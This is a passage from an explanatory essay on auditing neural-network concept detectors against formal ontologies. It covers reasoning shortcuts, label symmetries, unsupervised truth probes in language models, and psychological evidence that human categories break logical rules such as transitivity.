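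Across 75 models, this distance had absolute correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with accuracy on four strongly shifted collections, compared with only 0.09 to 0.52 for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. On a fifth collection, which looks much like ImageNet, the correlation was 0.98 for ordinary accuracy and 0.58 for the distance.

Some of the advantage may come from mixing two families of models. Within each family, ordinary accuracy predicted performance well on most of the collections, but models trained with language did better on shifted data than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. Hierarchies that a program built by clustering image features also worked, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.93 on the four shifted collections. The result therefore doesn't depend on the hierarchy that people wrote, and it isn't direct evidence about whether "dog" and "animal" agree inside a network.

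The most promising internal evidence is causal. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model still computes the intermediate results a task needs. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. It should check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, then combine the two results.

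On familiar questions, the researchers find the part of the activations that carries such intermediate results. For a new question, they copy that part into the model's runs on other questions. If the output reliably changes to the answer the model gave to the new question, they predict that this answer is correct. The method improved the average AUC by about 14% over earlier methods across five tasks, including versions with changes such as a lira sign in place of a dollar sign.

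This task has a rule that an auditor could state as an axiom: a price is in range exactly when it is above the lower bound and below the upper one. Huang and colleagues did not count violations of this rule, but their method identifies the internal variables needed to count them.

The geometry of a model's activations can also warn of misgeneralization. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) studied the clouds of activations that pictures of each object form in image classifiers. Reductions in two measures of these clouds, one of them their effective number of dimensions, predicted poor performance on shifted data more reliably than ordinary accuracy did. A logical check would have to compete with such measures, which need no ontology or named concepts.

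A direct test would take many models that perform equally well on familiar data, count their violations on that data, and check whether the count predicts their accuracy on shifted data. Li and colleagues' 270 models have the variety this test needs, since they score almost perfectly on familiar strings but behave very differently on new ones. CoinRun suggests that the count would miss some failures, because two rules can agree on every familiar input without violating any axiom there.

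## If every check passes, are the concepts the right ones?

Two different sets of names can fit the same axioms, just as two different rules can fit the same training data. Suppose an ontology consists of three axioms:

1. Dog ⊑ Mammal
2. Cat ⊑ Mammal
3. Dog ⊓ Cat ⊑ ⊥

Swapping "dog" and "cat" throughout the ontology exchanges axioms 1 and 2 and keeps the meaning of axiom 3, so the ontology stays the same. Suppose an auditor has perfect detectors for dogs and cats but has mixed up their labels, so that "dog" fires on all cats and "cat" on all dogs. If the "mammal" detector works, every picture satisfies all three axioms even though both labels are wrong. Testing more pictures wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the axioms hold for the mixed-up labels exactly when they hold for the correct ones.

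A renaming that leaves the axioms unchanged is a *symmetry*. If an ontology's only information about ten dog breeds is that they all exclude one another, any renaming of the breeds among themselves is a symmetry. There are 10! (3,628,800) ways to match ten detectors with the ten names, and if one of them passes the checks, they all do.

Adding axioms may not solve the problem. If the auditor adds Dog ⊑ Canine and Cat ⊑ Feline, swapping Dog with Cat and Canine with Feline still leaves the ontology unchanged. The new axioms expose mixed-up "dog" and "cat" detectors only if the "canine" and "feline" detectors have the right names. A mix-up can also go undetected when the ontology has no such symmetry. Without axiom 2, swapping Dog with Cat would change the ontology, but the mixed-up detectors would still pass because the cats that set off the "dog" detector are mammals.

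An auditor who trains a probe on labelled dogs is unlikely to end up with a cat detector, but only because of the labels, since the axioms do nothing to prevent this. The risk is greater when rules replace labels, as in some systems that learn their concepts from logic.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

*Neurosymbolic* systems combine a neural network that reads concepts from an input with fixed rules that turn the concepts into an answer. Their training data often include the correct answers but not the correct concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the *reasoning shortcuts* that can result, in which a system obeys its rules and gives the right answers, but its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

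In one of their examples, a system learns to add handwritten digits from two training pairs, a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. The system could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. Both answers would still be right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The mistake would show only on a new pair, such as a 4 and a 2, for which the system would answer 7 instead of 6. There are ten ways for two digits to make 9 and six ways to make 5, so 60 readings fit the training pairs and only one is correct.

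Their other main example is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Both concepts lead to the same action, so the network can classify pedestrians as red lights and the car will still stop every time. Suppose the rules then change so that in an emergency the car may proceed as long as there are no pedestrians. The network still classifies a pedestrian as a red light, so the car drives on. Marconato and colleagues point out that such errors also undermine formal proofs that the car always stops for pedestrians.

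A system can also satisfy a rule by never triggering it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit classifier with no labelled examples of 6. It has to learn to recognise 6s from the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, the original is a 6. The classifier can obey this rule without learning what a 6 looks like, by never identifying an upside-down image as a 9.

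### Searching for other names that fit

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In their first example, a network has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, which should stand for the digits 0 to 3. Each digit belongs to exactly one output, and there are two rules:

n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3.

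The first pair can be 0 and 3 or 1 and 2, in either order, which gives four possibilities. The second pair then gets the remaining two digits in either order. So eight assignments satisfy the rules, one intended and seven shortcuts.

One could look for shortcuts by swapping two names at a time and checking whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the rules hold after such a swap, they don't determine the names. But the rules may not determine the names even if every swap breaks them. Suppose an ontology for rock, paper, scissors states only which hand beats which. Swapping "rock" and "scissors" would make the axioms false, but renaming rock as scissors, scissors as paper and paper as rock leaves them all true. Takemura and colleagues give a numerical example with the same structure.

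Their detection method therefore considers all assignments. A solver receives the rules and the intended assignment, then searches for any other assignment that satisfies the rules. If it finds none, the rules determine the names. If it finds one, the researchers add a label for an output on which the two assignments differ and search again. In the example above, two labels are enough, because learning that n₀ is 0 leaves two assignments and then learning that n₁ is 1 leaves one. In general, if m assignments fit the rules and there are r names, identifying the right assignment takes at least log m / log r labels.

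In tests of the method on eight benchmarks, each search took about half a second or less. The rules determined the names in only two benchmarks, even when each name could be used only once. In two driving benchmarks, the solver stopped at its limit of 10,000 alternatives. These searches used only a few made-up examples, and a full training set would rule out some of the alternatives.

When names could be reused, the digit benchmarks needed only one or two labels to remove the shortcuts, but one driving benchmark needed 21, one for each output. For the other driving benchmark, Takemura and colleagues report that their repair methods did not remove the shortcuts within 100 rounds. This is hard to reconcile with their proof that labeling every ambiguous output is always enough, since that benchmark also has only 21 outputs.

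Their definition of symmetry assumes that all outputs take their names from one list. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that this doesn't fit four of the eight benchmarks, where one output might be a color and another a shape. In one of them, padding the lists to the same length makes symmetries seem unable to explain 91% of the pairs of solutions. Under Xu's corrected definition, which gives each output its own list, symmetries explain every pair.

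Xu also trained networks on digit arithmetic to see which shortcuts they learned. All 94 shortcuts occurred when the product was 0, where the network can misread one digit without changing the answer. Symmetries accounted for about 70% of them. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, the shortcuts moved to 7. Twelve other answers allowed shortcuts in theory, but none appeared. A search for symmetries can therefore show which mix-ups the rules permit, but not which ones training will produce.

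An auditor could run a similar search on an ontology before examining any network. The solver would look for ways to rename the classes and still get an equivalent set of axioms. Any class renamed in one of these ways needs other evidence to identify it, such as a labelled example.

### What one labelled example can do

A system can satisfy the rules of Sudoku and still misread the digits. A 4 × 4 board is valid if no digit repeats in any row, column or block. Swapping digits consistently never changes whether a board is valid, so all 24 ways of naming the four digits fit any collection of boards. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) trained systems to judge whether boards of handwritten digits are valid. A method that searched for readings consistent with the rules identified 32% of the digits correctly. Their own method, which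 also used one labelled image of each digit, identified 99%.

It builds on the work of Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their network turns each image into a vector z. The average vector of a concept's labelled examples is its *prototype*, and the probability that an image shows concept i depends on its distance from each prototype:

exp(−‖z − cᵢ‖²) / [ sum over j of exp(−‖z − cⱼ‖²) ],

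where cᵢ is the prototype of concept i. Training rewards the network both for obeying the rules and for classifying the labelled examples correctly.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia illustrate the difference with a picture of a dog that the network could name "dog", "cat", "duck" or "shark". Under the rules, dogs and cats are mammals, ducks are birds and sharks are fish. In an ordinary network, the training signal from these rules is about 1.0 for each name. With prototypes, it is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and almost 0 for "shark", so training mainly adjusts the name whose prototype the picture resembles most.

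They added prototypes to DeepProbLog, an established neurosymbolic system. The table shows the F1 for the concepts, not for the final answers.

| Task | No concept labels | Labels used for pretraining | Labels used for prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Patterns of shapes and colors | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Driving scenes | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

In the first two tasks, each concept had one labelled image. The rise from 4% to 96% on digits therefore combines the effects of the labels and the prototypes. Pretraining on the labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, gave 55%, so both mattered. On shapes and colors, the labels alone accounted for nearly all of the gain.

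The driving result is much less encouraging, even though 126 images had labels for all 21 concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's theory assumes that images of the same concept lie closest to the same prototype, so labeling one example is enough to label the rest. Pedestrians and traffic lights in street scenes plausibly vary too much for this assumption to hold.

Labelling some concepts doesn't necessarily make a model learn the others correctly. In the digit task, labelling every 4 and every 9 left DeepProbLog's F1 at 0.01. In the task with shapes and colors, the prototype method's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

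For an audit, a few labelled examples may therefore be more useful than many axioms. Suppose a correctly named "dog" detector fires on 95% of dogs, while a mislabelled one that really detects cats fires on 5% of dogs. If the detector fires on one labelled dog, that favors the correct name by 19 to 1. If it fires on two and its errors are independent, that favors the correct name by 361 to 1. Testing the three axioms about dogs, cats and mammals could not provide this evidence, however many pictures were used.

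Labelled examples can mislead too if they all share a setting, such as a lawn, so the auditor should vary it.

If there are no labels, *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) recommends that a system spread its probability evenly over the concepts the data can't distinguish. An auditor could similarly report that a detector responds to "dogs or cats, but not both" instead of choosing a name.

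### Looking for truth inside a language model

The same difficulty arises when researchers look for a language model's representation of truth. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which tries to find a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones without using any labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. For each statement S, the method trains a probe p so that

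p(S) + p(not S) ≈ 1.

A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy this condition too, so training also rewards confident answers.

If p meets the condition, so does 1 − p, which swaps true and false. This is the same mix-up as with dogs and cats, and a few labelled statements would resolve it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out the deeper problem that many properties other than truth also satisfy the condition, such as being what most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein had found in earlier experiments that the method was fragile, and Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

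Another of their examples is truth in some other possible world. In a world where Paris is in Spain, "Paris is in Spain" is true and its negation is false, and every other statement also has the opposite truth value to its negation. A probe for truth in that world would therefore satisfy every logical relation researchers tested. Checks against an ontology have the same limitation. If a network's detectors satisfy every axiom, they form a model of the ontology in the logical sense, but most ontologies have many models, so the detectors may not match the intended concepts.

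Some rival properties satisfy the condition only on certain data. One example, also from Herrmann and Levinstein, is "true and easy to verify online". If nobody can check a statement, such as "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even", neither it nor its negation has this property, which violates the condition. Including such statements in the data could therefore rule out this property, but not truth in another world.

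### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a language model's internal representation counts as a belief. The last column below extends them to a concept detector.

| Standard | A direction that represents truth | A "dog" detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | is mostly right about settled facts the model should know | fires on labelled dogs and on little else |
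| Coherence | gives consistent values to negations, combinations and paraphrases | obeys axioms such as Dog ⊑ Mammal |
| Uniformity | works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers | works in different settings and styles of picture |
| Use | influences the model's output in the way a belief should | influences the network's output in the way a concept of dogs should |

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Coherence alone is too weak a standard because too many properties other than truth are also coherent. Accuracy is also not enough by itself, because another property can match truth on the statements tested. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements without negations, each labelled true or false. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added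 negated statements. The probes had evidently learned something that coincided with truth only on statements without negations.

There is also some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the truth direction seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. A better method might still find a single representation that works for both.

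To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can change the representation and watch the output. If they shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, and the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence that the model relies on the representation. Such tests are harder to interpret when nobody knows what the model is trying to do, since both an honest model and a deceptive one would do better with accurate beliefs.

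All four standards together may not distinguish a representation of truth from one of common belief. A language model learns from human writing, so it could well use a representation of what most people believe when it chooses its words. On settled facts, which are the only ones researchers can score, that representation would also be accurate, coherent and uniform.

### Agreement without a causal link

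Unlike the other standards, use can't be checked from a table of detector firings. Two detectors may obey an axiom on every input even if the network never uses one concept to compute the other. So interventions, which can help explain violations, are needed even when no axiom is violated.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested the difference directly. They drew pictures of 18 invented classes, such as "dax", "blick" and "slup", each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A dax, for example, consists of ovals in a horizontal layout with clean edges, which makes Dax ⊑ Oval true by definition. For each of five image networks, they used a linear classifier to name the class from the final activations and linear probes to detect the layout, shape and edges.

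They put these systems through four tests, named after the unit tests that programmers write for software.

| Test | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | the class name depends on the right visual features | about 98% correct |
| Type | a probe for "vertical" also works on classes absent from its training | about 75% correct after training on one class per concept, and better with more |
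| Modularity | removing layout from the activations leaves shape and edges detectable | largely passed |
| Causality | removing layout stops the classifier from telling apart classes that differ only in layout | all five failed |

A dax and a slup differ only in layout. After the researchers removed the layout direction, the layout probes performed at or near chance, but the classifier still told such classes apart far better than chance. It was evidently using layout information that the probes did not detect. An auditor who compared only the classifier's answers with the probes' would have found that they nearly always agreed, at least on the classes used to train the probes, and might have concluded that the system recognizes a dax by its parts.

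Lovering and Pavlick also considered whether a network might recognize the parts in earlier layers and combine them later. At each layer, they compared the predictions of a classifier trained to name the class directly with those implied by the probes for its parts. The two had similar error rates in most networks, as one would expect if the class depended on the parts. But they usually made different mistakes on individual pictures until the last layer, a difference that can't be seen in the overall rates. Two classifiers that were both guessing would also disagree, though.

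The networks may also have failed the causality test because of the method used to remove concepts. It removes only information that a linear classifier can detect, and the main results come from removing a single direction. Removing more directions damaged every concept, including the ones that should have stayed intact. Lovering and Pavlick therefore leave open whether the same networks would pass with a better removal method.

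## Do human concepts obey these rules?

An audit checks whether a network follows rules that people wrote down, such as "every chair is a piece of furniture". But people often break these rules when they sort things into categories. A network that learned from human language and labels may break some rules because it copied how people use the words. So an auditor needs to know which rules people follow, and which ones a network should obey even if people don't.

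### Typical members and borderline cases

In 1975, Rosch and Mervis proposed that a category's members can be linked by family resemblance rather than by a definition they all meet. In this view, each member shares features with some of the others, but no feature has to be common to all. People judged items more typical when they shared more features with the rest of their category and fewer with contrasting categories. In experiments with artificial categories, people also learned such items more easily and identified them faster.

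People agree that a penguin is a bird, even if an odd one, so differences in typicality don't break any axiom. Borderline cases do cause problems. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students about 540 pairs of items and categories in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. A yes-or-no label for bookends therefore depends mostly on who gave it and when, which makes it a poor standard for a detector.

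### A car seat is a chair, and a chair is furniture

Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, tested whether people treat category membership as transitive, so that any member of a class of furniture is also furniture. Twenty students judged whether objects belonged to classes such as "chair" and "lamp", and then whether the objects and the classes were furniture. In 22% of the cases where a student accepted the class as furniture, the student also put the object in the class but denied that the object was furniture. Half of the students did this with a car seat.

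A second experiment with 22 students and eight general categories gave 21%. Of the 15 students who consistently counted clocks as furniture, 14 said that Big Ben is a clock but not furniture.

Hampton picked the objects to produce such answers and aimed for 25%, so these figures don't measure how common the effect is in daily life, but they do allow a rough comparison with networks. In the first experiment, students who had accepted a class as furniture placed objects in that class 848 times and called the object furniture in 561 of those cases, a consistency of 0.66. Consistency in the second experiment was 0.64. CLIP scored 0.63 on scene photographs at its loosest setting, although nobody had chosen those photographs to be difficult.

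Ambiguity in words like "chair" can explain at most roughly half of the 44 objects that divided the students most. If "chair" had one meaning for household chairs and another for anything with a seat and a back, a student who kept to the household meaning would deny both that a car seat is a chair and that it is furniture. But of the ten students who didn't break the chain for the car seat, eight accepted it as both. Across the 44 objects, students who didn't break the chain accepted both memberships about as often as they rejected both. The Big Ben result is less secure, because the students agreed too closely for this test to work.

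Hampton explains this by proposing that people judge by similarity. Chairs resemble other furniture because they have legs and stand in homes, while car seats resemble chairs because they have backs and people sit on them. Because these features are different, car seats can resemble chairs without resembling other furniture.

In the second experiment, the students judged the classes again after seeing all the objects, and the counterexamples didn't change their minds. Hampton concludes that they took "a chair is furniture" to mean that chairs are typically furniture. If so, they didn't contradict themselves, because they never accepted that every chair is furniture. Writing the sentence as the axiom Chair ⊑ Furniture adds that stronger claim.

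But adding "all" to the sentence doesn't always make people think about every member. *Thinking intuitively* (Hampton, 2012) describes an experiment in which people compared "All lambs are friendly" with "All dirty German lambs are friendly". If all lambs are friendly, then all dirty German lambs are too, so the first sentence can't be more likely than the second. Yet 46% of people chose the first as more likely, 4% chose the second, and 50% said they were equally likely.

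Sloman found a similar failure to pass a property down a hierarchy. He told people that apples have some unfamiliar property, or that fruit does, and asked how strongly this supported the conclusion that McIntosh apples have it. People judged the argument from apples to be stronger, although anyone who knows that McIntosh apples are apples and apples are fruit should find both arguments certain.

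### Chess, refrigerators and tree houses

People also break rules about "and", "or" and "not". Hampton asked people to rate activities as sports, as games and as "a sport which is a game". They judged that chess is not a sport but is "a sport which is a game". People apparently form a separate concept for the combination instead of working it out from its parts, like the separate probe for wet dogs in the earlier example.

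Hampton gives further examples in *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic*. The judgments in each row came from different groups of people, and the last column shows what logic would allow if the groups were alike.

| Item | First class | Second class | Combination | Logic allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | house furnishing: 90% | furniture: 70% | either one: 58% | at least 90% |
| Mushroom | fruit: 0% | vegetable: 50% | either one: 90% | 50% |
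| Tree house | dwelling: 74% | not a building: 20% | dwelling that is not a building: 100% | at most 20% |

### The guppy objection

Fuzzy logic, which might seem better suited to such judgments, faces a well-known objection that Osherson and Smith raised in 1981 to treating concepts as fuzzy sets. A guppy is not a very typical pet or a very typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. The Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product formulas for "and" can't rate a guppy higher as a pet fish than as a pet or a fish, because they never give a result higher than the lower of the two degrees they combine.

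This objection rested on intuition, so Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, tested it with 48 pictures. On a 10-point scale, one group of 20 people rated how well each picture fitted an adjective, another how well it fitted a noun, and a third how well it fitted the combination. For combinations such as "brown apple", where the adjective counts against the noun, the average ratings were 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the combination, whereas the minimum formula predicts 3.54 for the combination.

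Smith and Osherson had expected the minimum to work when the adjective had no bearing on the noun, but even then the combination scored 1.40 points above the lower rating. Using the higher rating instead worked well for these easier cases. However, it gave too low a figure for brown apples, and fuzzy logic normally uses that formula for "or", not "and".

One reply is that typicality differs from membership. Hampton suggests that membership reaches 1 once an item is similar enough to the typical member, while typicality can continue to rise. A guppy is then fully a pet, fully a fish and fully a pet fish, which the minimum formula allows. In an audit, a detector's score may well measure an input's typicality. If so, putting the score straight into a fuzzy formula would recreate the guppy problem.

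The distinction between membership and typicality doesn't explain everything, because the chess result concerns membership, and typicality can affect membership in a combination. Hampton describes a test with figures halfway between an A and an H. Everyone might agree that two such figures are red, but people could still be more willing to accept the one with the more typical red as a "red H".

Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, attribute much of the problem to fuzzy logic. They prefer supervaluation, which counts a vague statement as true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. This resembles testing an axiom at every reasonable cut-off. Supervaluation prevents "tall and not tall" from being partly true, but it still doesn't allow something to be a better example of a brown apple than of an apple.

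Other replies change the rule for combining concepts. Hampton predicted ratings for phrases like "a sport which is a game" with a formula based on the product of the ratings for the two parts, rescaled so that two borderline ratings give a borderline result. The formula explained about 94% of the variation in ratings for these phrases. Under it, a high rating for one part can make up for a low rating for the other. But no single formula fits every pair of concepts. People tend to leave things out of "hobbies or games" that they count as one or the other, and to include things in "fruits or vegetables" that they count as neither.

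Hampton therefore proposes that people merge the features of the two concepts. "Pet fish" loses "warm and cuddly" from pets and "lives in rivers and oceans" from fish, and it gains "lives in an aquarium". A guppy matches the new list better than either of the old ones. If a feature has importance a for one concept and b for the other, one version of the model gives it the importance

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

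for the combination. When one concept requires a feature (a = 1) and the other rules it out (b = 0), the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Hampton interprets this as a combination with no members, so even a theory built on typical features can represent disjoint classes.

### The case for strict rules

One defence of strict rules is that people make these judgments quickly and would correct them on reflection. Half of the people who compared the two statements about lambs did give the logical answer. Hampton also expects that most of the students in the furniture experiments would deny that all chairs are furniture if reminded of the counterexamples, although the experiments didn't test this. If so, reflection would make their judgments consistent, but they would give up the axiom instead of accepting car seats as furniture.

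Other evidence suggests that reflection has limited effects. Alxatib and Pelletier showed people a picture of five men and asked about the height of each. For one man, 45% agreed that he was "tall and not tall". Of 16 people who rejected both "tall" and "not tall" separately, 11 accepted the two together. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh found that people were no more inclined to treat categories as all-or-none in a technical context than in a practical one.

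A better defence is that some categories are meant to be strict, whatever people's intuitions are. Hampton (1998) points out that ordinary concepts of fish and birds differ from the biological ones. Whale ⊑ Mammal should stay strict even if someone finds whales more like fish than like mammals. Laws also need categories that cover unusual cases, since a court has to decide whether a regulation about vehicles applies to an electric scooter.

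Following these rules strictly matters most for safety. A self-driving car has to treat someone in a wheelchair or a carnival costume as a person, however atypical they look. If its network copied human judgments of typicality, it could be least reliable for these people. That error would be unacceptable even though the human habit of judging by resemblance would explain it.

### What does "is a" mean?

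Even a carefully built ontology can contain errors if its builders use "is a" for several relations. Brachman (1983), in *What is-a is and isn't*, catalogued the common meanings of "is-a" links in semantic networks, which are diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links. Brachman recommended breaking the link into its components and building knowledge systems from those.

"A dog is a mammal" relates two classes, while "Rex is a dog" places an individual in a class. "The dog is a species" describes the class itself. If a program treated all three as the same link, it could conclude that Rex is a species. Description logic avoids part of this confusion by writing Dog ⊑ Mammal for classes and Dog(rex) for individuals, but the notation doesn't show whether the person who wrote Chair ⊑ Furniture meant "every chair" or "typical chairs".

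Some systems dealt with exceptions by letting users cancel any property that didn't apply. In *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, Brachman (1985) objects that although this makes it easy to describe a three-legged elephant, it makes definitions impossible. If "has three sides" is only a default for triangles, a square could be a triangle with one property cancelled. An ontology that allows exceptions to some rules therefore still needs other rules that have no exceptions.

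### Faults in WordNet

Many of the experiments on hierarchies in networks took their correct answers from WordNet, which was not designed as a formal ontology. Gangemi, Guarino and Oltramari (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies*, examined its most general noun categories using principles from *OntoClean*, a method for finding classes wrongly treated as kinds of other classes. Gangemi, Guarino and colleagues (2003), in *Sweetening WORDNET with DOLCE*, continued this work on WordNet 1.6. Among other faults, they found that WordNet mixed individuals with classes. For instance, it listed Macao alongside kinds of territory, as if Macao were one of those kinds. Later versions of WordNet mark individuals separately.

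In OntoClean, a person first labels each class according to what membership involves. A class is *rigid* if its members can't leave it without ceasing to exist, as with "person". It is *anti-rigid* if every member could leave it, as with "student". An anti-rigid class can't contain a rigid one. If every person were a student, anyone who left school would stop being a person. Once the classes have labels, a program can search the hierarchy for links that break this rule.

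Other labels concern what makes something the same thing over time. A lump of clay survives being squashed but a vase does not, so a vase is made of clay but is not a kind of clay. A reasoner given only Vase ⊑ Clay would detect no contradiction. OntoClean can catch this kind of mistake, but it depends on people choosing the right labels.

These faults could mislead an audit. Suppose an ontology contains Apple ⊑ Food, and a network's "food" detector fires on apples in a bowl but not on rotten apples under a tree. The auditor would count the rotten apples as violations. But an apple can stop being food and still be an apple. In OntoClean's terms, "apple" is rigid and "food" is anti-rigid, so an OntoClean check would flag the axiom before anyone tested the network.

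### Which rules should bind?

An auditor can sort the rules by what a genuine counterexample would mean.

| Rule | How to treat it | What to make of an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Every triangle has three sides | strict, by definition | an error in the detectors or the network |
| Every whale is a mammal | strict, by scientific classification | an error, even if the whale looks like a fish |
| Every wheelchair user is a person | strict, for safety | an error that needs urgent attention |
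| Chairs are furniture | typical, or limited to household chairs | a car seat may reflect ordinary usage |
| Birds fly | typical | a penguin is no fault |
| Apples are food | limited to edible apples | a rotten apple shows that the rule was too broad |

For everyday categories, the auditor could repeat Hampton's procedure on the test pictures by asking people whether each object is a chair and whether it is furniture. If half of them call a car seat a chair but not furniture, a network that classifies it the same way is within the range of human usage. If the network also makes this exception for kitchen chairs, which people readily accept as furniture, the violation needs another explanation.

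An auditor can't identify the rules that people consider typical from percentages alone. As Sutherland, Cimpian and colleagues point out, people accept that mosquitoes carry malaria, although very few do, but reject "books are paperbacks", although most are. An auditor who kept every rule that holds for more than half of a class would therefore keep the rule about books and discard the one about mosquitoes. Statements with "all" are much easier to test, because one counterexample makes them false.

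The same word may need both a strict and an everyday class. A "fish" detector trained on captions could follow ordinary usage, while a biological ontology uses the word in a technical sense. If the auditor gives the two classes separate names, the biological axioms will apply only to a detector tested against the biological category.
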